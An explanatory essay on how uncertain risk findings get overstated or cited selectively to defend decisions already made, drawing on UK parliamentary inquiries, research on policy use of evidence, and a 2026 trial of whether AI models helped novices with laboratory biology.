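# How cautious risk research is used to justify policies already chosen, and what AI risk researchers can do about it

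## What counts as misusing a risk finding?

A risk finding is a research result about how likely or how bad a harm would be, stated with its uncertainty and the conditions under which it holds. Governments, regulators and companies consult such findings when they decide whether to ban a food, vaccinate a population or license a machine. They also cite findings to defend choices they had already made, and sometimes state a cautious result much more firmly than the researchers did. British members of parliament complained of this practice in 2006, calling it "policy-based evidence making". AI risk researchers now publish similarly hedged estimates, and governments read them.

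### A dam with a 3% chance of failure

Suppose engineers examine an old dam for a water ministry and conclude that it has a 3% chance of failing in any one year, with a 95% interval from 1% to 8%, if rainfall stays at past levels. Most real risk findings also include an estimate, a range of uncertainty, and an assumption the estimate depends on.

The 3% is the engineers' estimate, the single value they think their data best support. It is the chance that the dam fails within one year, and the risk accumulates over longer periods. If the yearly risk stays constant and each year is independent of the last, the chance that the dam survives ten years is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%. The chance of failure is therefore about 26% over ten years and about 60% over thirty. A speaker who leaves out the period can quote either "3%" or "60%" without changing anything in the study.

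The interval, 1% to 8%, is the range of values the engineers treat as compatible with their data. On the usual reading, the "95%" describes their method: if they could repeat the study many times with fresh data, about 95 in 100 intervals would contain the true value. This interval might still miss it. The range is also wide enough to matter, since its ends correspond to a 10% and a 57% chance of failure over ten years.

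The 3% is a conditional probability, the dam's yearly chance of failure if rainfall stays as it was. Calculating the overall chance also requires the probability of a wetter climate and the dam's chance of failure in that climate, and the engineers estimated neither. If, for example, there were an even chance of more rain and the yearly risk in that case were 9%, the overall risk would be half of 3% plus half of 9%, which is 6%. Anyone who quotes the 3% without its condition is implicitly assuming that rainfall will not change.

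Scope is what the study covers. The engineers studied whether one dam would fail. They did not study other dams, count the people downstream or work out what the ministry should do. That last omission is easy to overlook. Parkhurst (2017) illustrates it in *The politics of evidence* with a call for "evidence based" policy on dog ownership. A government that knows how often dogs bite and how much good they do their owners still has to decide whether to require muzzles, require licences or ban dogs outright. In the same way, a 3% risk is compatible with draining the reservoir, strengthening the wall, installing sirens in the valley or doing nothing.

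Words and numbers that limit a claim in these ways are hedges. The engineers' sentence has three, and a minister can leave out all three in a single soundbite.

### Selective citation and policy-based evidence making

Selective citation means citing the results that favour a position and leaving out those that do not. In December 2012 the British home secretary, Theresa May, claimed that 23 British workers would become unemployed for every 100 migrants who entered the country. Democratic Audit's *Government buries its own research* (2016) recounts that critics immediately accused her of cherry-picking, because the report that supplied the figure had found no overall significant effect of immigration on employment. Her department, the Home Office, meanwhile delayed publishing its own analyses.

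People can misuse a risk finding even when it is true. Dominic Cummings, a British government adviser, wrote that the evidence showed some chains of charter schools and academies doing much better than average state schools. Times Higher Education's *Academics must rebut policy-based 'evidence'* contrasts this with the most authoritative finding available at the time, from a report for the US Department of Education, that charter schools had no positive impact on test scores. Both statements can be true, since some chains can beat the average while charter schools as a whole do not. A fact-checker who looked only at Cummings's sentence might well pass it.

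Policy-based evidence making goes further. It means seeking or commissioning research to support a policy already decided. The term became common largely through *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making*, a report by the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, the group of MPs who scrutinise the British government's use of science. The committee published it on 8 November 2006, according to its *First Special Report* (2007), after a year's inquiry with case studies on medical scanners, illegal drugs and identity cards. *Policy v. Evidence* (2009), a blog post by Heresy Corner, reprints a passage in which the committee wrote that ministers should not pick out evidence for "an already agreed policy", or "commission research in order to produce a justification for policy". The committee referred to this as "so-called" policy-based evidence making, which suggests that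 the phrase was already in use.

The MPs found it unacceptable for a minister to claim an evidence base that did not exist, or to commission, publish or cite evidence in a biased way simply to affirm a decision. They did not demand that all policy follow from evidence. Phil Willis, who chaired the committee, emphasised this a week later in *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making*, a talk with the same title as the report. Willis (2006) said that governments have every right to act without evidence, and gave the ban on fox hunting as an example of a policy with a mainly political or ideological basis.

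Its requests to ministers followed from that distinction. The government's reply, which the *First Special Report* prints together with the committee's recommendations, allows a comparison of what the MPs asked for with what they got. They wanted ministers to:

- acknowledge openly when a policy has no evidence behind it, or when they are knowingly going against the evidence, "maybe for very good reason";
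- make clear when other factors decided the matter, "including political expediency";
- publish all the evidence used in making a policy and explain how they used it;
- attach to any policy that they call evidence-based a statement of how strong that evidence is and of what kind, with somebody checking the quality of the statement.

The government agreed that some decisions rightly take account of factors other than evidence, and it committed to publishing its evidence and reasoning, subject to confidentiality. It promised only to consider whether stating the strength of the evidence was workable, given the amount of work involved. This was arguably the most effective of the requests, because a department that had to write "moderate evidence, one study, assumes unchanged rainfall" beside each claim would find it harder to drop those caveats later.

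### Four tests

The committee named the offence but gave no procedure for recognising it. The four tests below are meant for that purpose and do not come from the committee or any other official body.

1. Did the decision-makers settle on the policy before they consulted the finding?
2. Would they have kept the policy if the finding had come out the other way?
3. Does their public claim go beyond what the study showed?
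4. Did they leave out contrary evidence?

Suppose the water ministry in the dam example wants the reservoir's land for housing. In March, the cabinet approves the draining and signs a contract with a builder. In June, the engineers deliver their 3% estimate. In July, the minister announces that the government has no choice because science shows the dam is going to fail. She does not mention that a second, equally competent team put the yearly risk at 0.5%. The answer to all four questions is yes in this case. The cabinet had decided three months before the report arrived, and because it had already signed a contract, a reassuring result probably would not have stopped the work. The minister presented a 3% yearly risk under stated rainfall as a certainty, and the public never heard about the lower estimate.

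The same sequence of events would not involve misuse if the minister gave a different speech. In this version, she says in July that the cabinet chose in March to drain the reservoir for housing, and that two teams of engineers have since reported. She says one team puts the yearly risk of failure at about 3%, perhaps as low as 1% or as high as 8%, if rainfall does not change, and the other puts it at 0.5%. She adds that she thinks the risk strengthens the case for draining. The decision still came first, and the opposite finding would not have changed it, but she has described the research accurately and been candid about the part it played.

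A decision-maker who chose a policy before seeing a risk finding, and would have chosen it even if the research had found the opposite, has not necessarily misused the finding. It becomes misuse if they also say or imply that the finding led to the decision. They are then using the research for the authority it lends, which scholars call symbolic use. Overstating a study or hiding contrary evidence is misuse regardless of when the decision was made, even if the decision-maker read the full report first.

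The question about the opposite finding needs the most care, because some positions do not depend on risk at all. Parkhurst's example is abortion in the United States, where opponents do not object because they think the procedure harms women's health, and many supporters would still defend it as a right even if it did. Neither side is dishonest for holding firm, though it would be dishonest to present a health study as the reason. A decision can also have several sufficient grounds. Paul Wiles, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, spoke at the same meeting as Willis and stressed that ministers take advice from many quarters, which is not easy to reconcile, according to the summary in the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Scientific Advice, Risk and Evidence Based Policy Making* (2006). If the dam also leaks and is expensive to maintain, a ministry might take the 3% seriously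 even though it would have drained the reservoir without it.

British officials had already accepted a version of this test, at least for pilot schemes. A 2003 Cabinet Office review, which the government quoted in its reply to the committee, said that where a policy is "already cast in stone, a pilot is redundant" and officials should not run one.

Leaving out contrary evidence is also a matter of degree. No speech can list every study, and some may be too weak to mention. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright told the committee, in evidence that Heresy Corner also reprints, that the best decisions rest on the total evidence, taking into account how secure each result is. By that standard, the minister could ignore an untrained person's opinion of the dam but not a competent second survey.

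Whether a finding has been misused is a separate question from whether the policy is good. Suppose a collapse would do £1 billion of damage, and lowering the water, at £5 million a year, would remove the danger. At the estimated 3% yearly chance of collapse, the expected loss from leaving the dam alone is £30 million a year, and across the interval it ranges from £10 million to £80 million. Lowering the water costs less than the expected loss at every point in that range, so it is a sensible policy. A minister who ordered it and announced that the dam was certain to collapse would still be misusing the finding. Her critics would be right to object to the announcement, but they would be wrong to conclude from it that the water should not be lowered.

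A government that wants to do nothing can also misuse a finding. A minister with no money for repairs could say, accurately, that engineers had put the risk "as low as 1%" and leave out the 8%. That is selective citation within a single study. He could also keep quoting the 3% after several years of heavier rain, when its condition no longer holds. The question of misuse arises both for reassurance, as in the British government's assurances about beef during the BSE ("mad cow") epidemic, and for drastic action, as in the American mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976.

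The four tests can miss what Parkhurst calls issue bias, where appeals to evidence steer a debate towards some questions and away from others. Parkhurst distinguishes this from technical bias, where people use evidence in ways that break good scientific practice. A minister could pass all four tests by quoting the dam study accurately, with all its hedges, but talk about nothing else and so keep the valley's farmers from raising the question of who loses their land. This is a reason not to rely on the tests alone, though issue bias concerns how the debate is conducted more than how the finding is treated.

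### Proving that the decision came first

Anyone who has both the study and the speech can check whether the speech claims more than the study supports, and a literature search will usually turn up evidence that was left out. But an outsider normally needs internal documents to learn when a government decided on a policy. Minutes can record the decision and the reasons people gave at the time. Successive drafts of a statement can show that a conclusion was written before the research was available, or that a hedge was removed between versions. An inquiry can collect both kinds of document and question the people who wrote them.

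Such papers are hard to get. The government explained to the committee that Section 35 of the British Freedom of Information Act lets ministers and officials develop policy frankly by exempting some of their information and advice from release, subject to a public interest test. Once the government has decided, the Act gives particular weight to disclosing the factual information. An outsider is therefore more likely to obtain the engineers' figures than the memo explaining why the ministry wanted them.

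Parliament has tried to get round this with "evidence checks". Institute for Government's *Making evidence check work* describes how a select committee asks the government for a statement of the evidence behind a policy, then publishes it online for academics, practitioners and the public to criticise. The Institute for Government also worked with other organisations on a transparency framework, which a report hosted by the Nuffield Foundation (2019) uses to assess whether someone outside government could see what a department proposes, why, and on what evidence, if any. Both are good ways to expose thin or one-sided evidence. They are less good at showing whether a department had the evidence before it chose the policy, because it can write a good account of the evidence afterwards.

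Dates seldom show whether a policy was chosen before the research behind it. According to UK Parliament's *The Legislative Process*, the introduction of a bill is one of the final steps in a long process of policy development, so a study published a month before the bill may have come out a year after the decision. Dates can also make a decision seem to precede the findings when it didn't. If the ministry had announced the draining in March and the engineers had published in June, the engineers might still have briefed the ministry in February. Dates come closest to proof when a government acts before any results exist. William Solesbury, a researcher on evidence-based policy, told the committee that ministers were often keen to extend pilots "before results are ready". Even then, officials may have seen interim figures.

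It is even harder to infer motive from timing. In 2006 the home secretary, John Reid, ordered a pause in the Home Office's research publications. Newspapers took it as an attempt to bury bad news, since a study of how easily criminals could obtain guns was about to appear. The Home Office said that a new minister wanted to review forthcoming publications and decide how to handle publications in future, and it spoke of improving quality. The criminologist Reece Walters, in his half of Hope and Walters's *Critical thinking about the uses of research*, has no sympathy for the department, but he sets out both explanations and does not claim to know which is right.

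His co-author, Tim Hope, had made a more specific complaint to the committee. He said the Home Office had commissioned two case studies of burglary reduction and written up only one, "presumably" because burglary had fallen further there. Hope was inferring the motive, and documents would be needed to confirm it. The committee said it could not judge whether such allegations were true. It asked the government's chief scientific adviser to investigate without waiting for a formal complaint, because the researchers most likely to complain were funded by the departments they would be complaining about. The government agreed that credible allegations deserved investigation but left open who should carry it out.

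## Why do decision-makers look for research after they have decided?

A ministry that has already signed a contract to drain a reservoir may still want a report from respected engineers, because it would help the ministry answer opponents and win over other departments. Social scientists have described such uses of research since the 1970s. More recent experiments add a less deliberate explanation, that officials tend to read new evidence as support for what they already believe.

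### Research as ammunition

In 1979 the American sociologist Carol Weiss described seven ways of using research in her paper *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*. According to the Social Science Research Council's entry on the paper, she wrote it after years of work with the US government and thought it could leave social scientists less disappointed with their influence.

Two of Weiss's seven uses of research are what most people mean by evidence-based policy. In one, a discovery turns out to have a practical use and somebody builds a policy on it. In the other, an official who lacks an answer looks for a study and acts on the result. In a third use, officials work a problem out together with researchers, lobbyists, journalists and anyone else involved. The fourth, which Weiss called "enlightenment", is the slow spread of ideas from many studies into the way officials think. In a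 fifth, research and policy just follow the same intellectual fashions.

The two remaining uses, political and tactical, explain why someone would want research after deciding. In political use, interest or ideology has already fixed people's positions, so a new study is unlikely to change their minds, and whichever side likes the result uses it as ammunition. Weiss did not think this improper as long as nobody distorted the findings. Tactical use does not depend on the result. An agency under pressure can delay acting by saying it is waiting for a study, or it can point to the eminent scientists it funds. A water minister who quotes the 3% risk against protesting farmers is making political use of the dam study. If she orders another survey to avoid questions until after an election, she is using research tactically, and may never read the report.

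### When to expect symbolic use

The political scientist Christina Boswell observed that scholars had long noticed the symbolic use of research without working out when to expect it. In *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge*, Boswell (2008) distinguishes two symbolic functions. Research has a legitimising function when being seen to consult it makes an organisation look more competent, which strengthens the organisation's claim to money or to control of a policy area. It has a substantiating function when it gives authority to a particular position in a dispute.

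Her predictions depend partly on how an organisation earns its standing. Some organisations earn it through results, such as repaired roads, and so have reason to want research that improves those results. Others earn it through what they announce and decide. They have more to gain from looking well informed, especially if they feel insecure and the people around them respect expertise. Substantiating use can occur in either kind of organisation, depending on the dispute.

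| Use of research | Where Boswell expects it | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental | Organisations that depend on results and know that they lack information | Decision-makers follow the research closely and have no special interest in publicity |
| Legitimising | Organisations that depend on statements and decisions, among people who value research | Loose ties between researchers and decision-makers, and wide publicity |
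| Substantiating | Any organisation in a dispute that the parties agree evidence should settle | Topics that follow the lines of the dispute, and selective publicity |

The condition in the bottom row implies that, if Boswell is right, research is most worth misusing where people respect it. A health study is of little use to either side in the abortion dispute, but nearly everyone agrees that engineers should have a say on whether a dam is safe, so a minister gains much more by claiming their support.

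The right-hand column is useful when outsiders can't see internal papers, because they can often still find out who read a study, when it was due and how widely the department advertised it.

Boswell looked for these signs in the European Migration Network, which the European Commission's justice department set up in 2002 to supply research on immigration and asylum. She did nine interviews, collected questionnaires from ten officials and sat in on three meetings. The network's official purpose was to improve EU policy. Yet its study of voluntary return was due months too late for governments' discussions of the subject, and its study of asylum reception came out after the relevant directive had taken effect. Few of the department's policy staff knew about the studies. The Commission nevertheless paid for glossy brochures and posted them to members of the European Parliament with letters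 from the director general.

The lateness of the studies proves little by itself, since Boswell partly blames poor coordination. But few colleagues read the studies and the Commission promoted them heavily, and this combination looks like legitimising use. Substantiating use came later, when the network took up sensitive topics that governments were reluctant to negotiate on, such as migrants working in health care. Boswell thinks senior officials hoped to get governments used to discussing these topics. The staff who ran the network still insisted that it informed policy, so one organisation can evidently want the same research for different reasons at the same time.

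Boswell chose the Commission because it met her conditions unusually well, and she called the case a "plausibility probe" rather than a test. The case shows that symbolic use happens, but not how often.

### Six months in a policy team

*Telling policy stories* (Stevens, 2011) describes from the inside how officials pick their evidence. Alex Stevens, a British academic, spent six months of 2009 as a policy adviser in a civil service team working on crime and social policy. He took notes on what he saw and interviewed five colleagues at the end. His own team gave him permission, but he did not ask everyone he observed, because he thought people would behave differently if they knew he was studying them.

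Stevens's colleagues believed in evidence and had far too much of it. He counted 15 types in use, including government data, academic papers, opinion polls, consultants' reports, personal experience and the television drama *The Wire*, and people usually found their material through Google. Very little of it showed what officials needed to know, such as what a measure would cost and whom it might harm. One colleague described starting each project by looking for the best figures and ending up with "the odd case study" and some anecdotes. The team had plenty of material but hardly anything conclusive, so it had to choose, and it chose what made a persuasive story.

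The team most needed to persuade other officials, since a proposal could not proceed until senior civil servants and ministers in several departments had agreed to it. Stevens once had to draft a passage on what a social problem cost the country. His colleagues took out the uncertainties he had included, and he tried to restore some whenever the draft came back to him. When an analyst in another department objected to the figures, the colleague in charge replied that they were reliable because an academic, meaning Stevens, had produced them. Stevens said he would never have published them in that form. "We don't want to overclaim, but we need to sell the policy," his colleague told him. The published document had a headline estimate that the team had taken from an earlier government report, with no supporting evidence. An annex contained some of the caveats.

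Career incentives had the same effect. Staff expected to change jobs every two or three years, so they had little time to learn a subject, and they depended on senior people who found them useful. One civil servant recalled that when evidence was turning against a prominent policy, his boss jokingly invited him to suggest a rethink and "see how far that takes you in your career".

Stevens also saw officials accept a finding and then ignore it. The epidemiologist Richard Wilkinson told a seminar of senior civil servants that income inequality causes many social problems, and the two who led the discussion called his case "compelling" and "convincing". The next morning Stevens emailed his colleagues to ask what policies might follow, and nobody replied. In another meeting someone told him that the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, "is not a policy lever that we can pull".

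Stevens concludes that officials selected evidence in ways that protected the existing distribution of power, without having to lie. Another, more ordinary explanation for the lever remark is that a team working on crime does not set taxes. Stevens worked in unusually politicised fields, and he does not claim that his colleagues represented the whole civil service. He looked for exceptions and found some papers and discussions that included evidence challenging current policy, but none of it led to a change while he was there.

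### Bad use of evidence and narrow use of evidence

Stevens's colleagues broke good scientific practice when they cut the caveats from his figures. They also left inequality out of their plans, which did not break good scientific practice, since nobody misquoted a study. Parkhurst (2016) calls the first technical bias and the second issue bias, and discusses both in detail in *Appeals to evidence for the resolution of wicked problems*.

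Technical bias can enter when people create evidence, select it or interpret it. Tobacco companies ran research designed to make smoking look less harmful than it is. In arguments over climate change, each side has accused the other of choosing start and end years that produce the trend it wants. In Malawi, a politician who opposed circumcising men to prevent HIV misinterpreted the results of trials. The trials had found that circumcision reduced the relative risk of infection by about 60%, so if 5 in 100 uncircumcised men became infected over some period, about 2 in 100 circumcised men would. The politician objected that circumcised men still had a 40% chance of catching the virus.

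Issue bias can occur even when every study is sound and everyone reads it correctly. Researchers who evaluate a gun law can measure accidental deaths or how criminals behave when citizens carry weapons, and the choice tends to favour one side's policy. A rule that prefers the most rigorous evidence can also favour some policies over others. By 2001 researchers had tested Viagra in 16 randomised trials, all of which showed that it worked, but Parkhurst points out that this does not make it a public health priority.

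Parkhurst thinks political competition makes much of this predictable. A politician who gives up an advantage for accuracy may lose to one who doesn't, so Parkhurst expects politicians to put accuracy second unless voters insist on it. Complaining that evidence has been misused can itself be a political tactic. In 2013 Japan Tobacco International bought full-page advertisements in British newspapers that dismissed a plan for plain cigarette packets as "policy-based evidence". Regulators later banned the advertisements for making false claims.

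The largest body of data on selection comes from the United States. *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, *Science*, 2025) compared the research that congressional committees and think tanks cited between 1995 and 2021. Documents from Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican-controlled committees, and the gap between left-leaning and right-leaning think tanks was wider. Only around 5% or 6% of the cited papers were cited by both sides.

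If each side picked studies to suit its position, we would expect an overlap this small. The overlap could also be small because the parties care about different questions, which would be issue bias, or because their staff rely on different experts. Citation data cannot distinguish between these explanations or show whether a committee had decided before its staff began to search.

### Misreading a table

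Experiments can show more directly how officials reason. Several use an arithmetic problem whose quick answer is wrong. Suppose that 300 patients use a skin cream and 200 of them get better, while 110 patients go without and 90 get better. Only two-thirds of the patients who used the cream recovered, compared with about 82% of those who did not, but the cream looks effective at a glance because 200 recoveries is more than 90. Readers tend to stop at the quick answer if they like it, and have a reason to check it if they don't.

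In *Biased Policy Professionals*, Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) tested whether policy professionals' own views affected how they read data. The respondents were 2,878 staff of the World Bank and the Department for International Development (DFID), which then ran Britain's foreign aid. One in five got a table about a skin cream. The others got the same numbers labelled as a study of whether raising the minimum wage increased the incomes of the poorest 40%. The arithmetic was identical, so someone who cared only about the data should have done equally well on both. Although both employers formally require their staff to be impartial, the researchers found confirmation bias, with errors that followed respondents' own views on redistributing income.

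The result applies to individuals, and an organisation's procedures, such as peer review, might catch their mistakes. Dercon, who was DFID's chief economist, similarly said in *From Biased Bureaucrats to Mindful Mandarins* (2016) that the findings did not mean the organisations were biased, only that using evidence is hard. A further experiment he ran with Banuri and Gauri suggested that discussion among colleagues may reduce some of the errors. But the three also warn that policy staff are often good at finding sympathetic reviewers and burying doubtful assumptions in footnotes.

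Elected politicians make the same kind of mistake. For *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2017), Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues invited all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors to a 2014 survey, and 954 took part. The councillors first said how far they favoured public or private provision of services. They then saw invented performance figures for two suppliers and had to say which had done better, a question with only one correct answer. Some saw the suppliers labelled A and B, and others saw them labelled public and private.

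When providers were labelled public or private, councillors tended to misread figures that went against their politics. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* describes the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same results among ordinary voters. Christensen and Moynihan report that in an experiment of this type, local politicians did well at picking the better provider when the figures had no bearing on their beliefs, so poor arithmetic does not explain the misreading.

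The Danish researchers had expected more evidence to weaken the influence of prior attitudes. Earlier work on American voters suggested that people defend their views against a little contrary information but give way when the contrary share becomes overwhelming. In their third experiment, Baekgaard and colleagues varied the amount of data while keeping the suppliers' relative performance the same. The councillors' prior attitudes had more influence when there was more data. This may be because people with strong views respond to a challenge by arguing back, or because a longer table gives them more numbers to choose from. The result suggests that more data alone will not win over a hostile committee. It does not rule out a tipping point, because the experiment changed the amount of information rather than the share that contradicted a belief.

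All of these were surveys with nothing at stake, and people making real decisions might be more careful or more defensive. If the results do carry over, misuse is harder to recognise. One of the four tests is whether decision-makers would have kept the policy if the finding had gone against it. A councillor who misread the finding could sincerely say they would have dropped the policy, even though the finding did go against it.

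### Mayors who changed course

Research can also change what governments do. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and revised their beliefs after hearing them. In the other, the researchers told a randomly chosen group of mayors about studies showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. These mayors' municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters than those of mayors who weren't told.

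Mayors were chosen at random to hear about the studies, so those who already meant to send letters should have been about equally common in both groups. The difference between the groups must therefore have come from hearing about the studies. Most cases lack this random choice, which makes it hard to tell whether the decision or the research came first.

Reminder letters are an easy case, though, because they are cheap and bring in money, and no party has campaigned against them. The mayors probably had no fixed position to defend, whereas Danish councillors argue about private provision all the time. Both sets of results fit Boswell's view that contested policies encourage substantiating use, but nobody has shown this directly by running the same experiment on a contested policy and an uncontested one in the same governments.

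### How common is each use?

There is no reliable count of how often governments use research instrumentally and how often symbolically, partly because "use" is hard to define. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a report from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, describes use as elusive because it looks different in each institution where people study it. One study can also serve several purposes. A finance ministry might change its mind because of the dam report while the water ministry quotes it to defend a contract.

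In Canadian surveys by Réjean Landry and colleagues, officials made most use of university research in education and information technology, according to the National Academies' summary. The surveys do not show how much of that research arrived after a decision.

The remaining evidence is informed opinion. Weiss wrote in 1977 that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to find a solution. Conaway, who has spent her career bringing research and policy closer together, thinks this gradual influence is probably far more common than direct influence. Boswell expects symbolic use in most government departments but calls this a surmise. All five civil servants Stevens interviewed could recall cases in which the government had not used the evidence, but this shows only that people in the job are familiar with such cases.

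Instrumental use is also easier to measure than symbolic use. Researchers can give a finding to some officials and withhold it from others, as the Brazilian team did, then compare what the two groups do. This works poorly for symbolic use, because an official who has already decided will behave in much the same way whatever the study found. Most of what is known about symbolic use therefore comes from people who watched officials at work or read their documents afterwards, usually in disputes that were already notorious.

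## How does an uncertain finding become a firm justification?

Over several drafts, Alex Stevens's civil service colleagues took the uncertainties out of a cost estimate until little more than a headline figure was left. American intelligence agencies did something similar in 2002, when they turned a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons into a public white paper. In both cases a cautious finding hardened through small edits, many of which could pass for tidying up. Seven such changes are easy to picture with the imaginary dam and its 3% yearly chance of failure:

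1. The interval is dropped. "3%, with a 95% interval from 1% to 8%" becomes "3%".
2. A speaker quotes one end of the interval, and the risk is "as high as 8%".
3. A condition disappears, such as "if rainfall stays at past levels".
4. A scenario becomes a forecast. "If the climate turns wetter, the risk would be 9%" becomes "the risk will be 9%".
5. "No significant difference" becomes "no difference". Engineers who could not tell whether repairs had made a dam safer find themselves quoted as having shown that repairs don't work.
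6. A speaker stretches a narrow result, so that a study of one dam becomes a study of the country's dams.
7. A minister says that the engineers, who only supplied the 3%, support draining the reservoir.

### A trial with 153 novices

Real studies give a speaker more numbers to choose from. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that people could cite for very different policies on AI. The researchers wanted to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than with the tools they would otherwise have. The AI systems were large language models (LLMs), the kind used in chatbots.

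By early 2025 these models were beating specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, one of the trial's senior researchers recalls in an account published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models. It was unclear whether an untrained person could use that knowledge to do practical laboratory work.

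The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked independently on five laboratory tasks, using only low-risk materials. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from. The preregistered main outcome was whether a participant completed three core tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence.

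In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the three tasks, against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. One more success would have brought the AI group almost level, and two more would have put it ahead. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language summary from Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, makes the same point about one or two lucky participants. It also rounds the results to 5% and 7%, which makes a gap of one person look a little wider.

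The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range runs from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues ran a further analysis, not planned before the trial, that pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that novices with AI would succeed at a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as often as novices without it, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A credible interval can be read more directly than a confidence interval. Given the researchers' model and starting assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio lies inside it, and about an 85% probability that AI helped at all. The interval for finishing the whole core sequence also ends at 2.62, but this is a coincidence.

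### "AI raises success by 40%"

Someone who quotes the researchers' estimate of 1.42 without its interval can claim that AI raises novices' success by 40%. But the interval includes ratios below 1, which would mean AI reduced their success. The claim also omits that the analysis was unplanned and that the estimate is for a single task. Making a virus requires completing the whole sequence of tasks, and the AI group did slightly worse on that.

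"By 40%" is also ambiguous. If 10 in 100 novices manage some task without AI, a 42% increase would bring that to about 14 in 100, though a listener might take "by 40%" to mean 50 in 100. Across the whole credible interval, the number would range from about 7 to about 26.

Even the core sequence alone has two estimates. The raw count gives a ratio of 0.79, while the researchers' pooled model gives 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. The model's estimate is higher because it also uses results from the other tasks, and the AI group did better on most of them. Both are legitimate estimates of the same thing, so a speaker can make AI look like a help or a hindrance by citing only one.

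Dropping an interval matters more when the decision depends on where in the interval the true value lies. Lowering the water behind the imaginary dam was worth the cost anywhere in the interval, but in the AI case, an official who would do nothing about a ratio of 0.74 might well want restrictions at 2.62.

### "AI could more than double success"

This claim uses the top of the interval and omits the rest. The word "could" keeps it literally true, so it might pass a fact-check. An opponent could cite the bottom of the interval and say, just as truthfully, that AI could reduce novices' success by a quarter.

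Focusing on the upper end can be reasonable, since people who plan for rare disasters often prepare for the worst plausible case. An official might say, "The best estimate is a modest increase, but we are preparing for the possibility that it is more than double." That is a fair use of the trial, because the listener learns that 2.62 is the upper end of a range and that the researchers' best estimate is lower.

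### Lost conditions and borrowed scenarios

The trial may overstate the real risk in some ways and understate it in others. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, so members of the public might have got less help from them. The participants were also given a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and having to obtain these would make a real attempt harder. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. More practised users might have got more help from the models.

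The trial's date also limits what it can support. Anyone who cites this trial in late 2026 to claim that "AI does not help novices" is relying on evidence about models that are more than a year old. Hong and colleagues point out that specialised biology models have appeared since, and they caution against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", meaning the most harm that the most advanced models might enable.

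The trial also contains a scenario that someone could pass off as a forecast. To work out how many people to recruit, the researchers assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, then calculated how large a trial would need to be to detect that difference. A careless reader could report this as "scientists expect AI to more than double novices' success". The difference between a planning assumption and a forecast is small, since researchers presumably plan around numbers they find plausible. But in a companion study, specialists and experienced forecasters made actual forecasts of 12% without AI and 27% with it. These can be checked against the results, and both were much too high.

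### "AI gives no help"

Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the main outcome. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four, so the main outcome gives no reason to think that AI helped.

The trial is only weak evidence that AI didn't help. The researchers calculated that a trial like theirs would have only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the expected number of successes in the AI group from about 5 to 9 or 10. Anyone who concludes from this trial that "AI gives no help" is treating a doubling as ruled out, when the trial would probably have missed one. They are also leaving out the participants' partial progress, even though a larger share of the AI group completed all but one of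 the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

The null result is still informative. According to the account METR published, it surprised most specialists, and several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. That is a reasonable response to a trial that found less uplift than they had predicted, but lowering the estimates to zero would not be.

Writers can leave out a finding's uncertainty without intending to mislead. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, reports that LLMs "didn't significantly help" and gives no uncertainty interval. A statistician would take the phrase to mean that the trial did not detect an effect, but in ordinary English it means that the models did not help much. The article does warn that the results can be hard to interpret.

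Hong and colleagues' own abstract is also a little firmer than their data. They conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures. This is defensible in absolute terms, because the 95% interval for the difference between the groups ends at about 7 extra successes per 100 novices. But fewer than 7 in 100 succeeded without AI, so 7 more would double the success rate.

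### Stretching the result and borrowing the experts

In the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reported much greater uplift. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Participants worked on biology problems at a computer and did no laboratory work. The two studies can both be right, because AI may help far more with answering questions than with laboratory work. A campaigner for restrictions could cite the 4.16 figure as if it applied to making a virus, and an opponent could cite Hong and colleagues' null result as if it applied to everything AI can do in biology.

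A press officer could also present one result from the trial as if it described the whole trial. On the cell culture task, 53 of the 77 people with AI succeeded, against 42 of the 76 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI and 40 of 64 without, and that difference was significant. The press officer could truthfully write that "AI significantly improved novices' success in the laboratory", but a reader would not learn that this held for only one of five tasks, and only among the people with the best attendance. The researchers also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes it more likely that at least one would look significant by chance.

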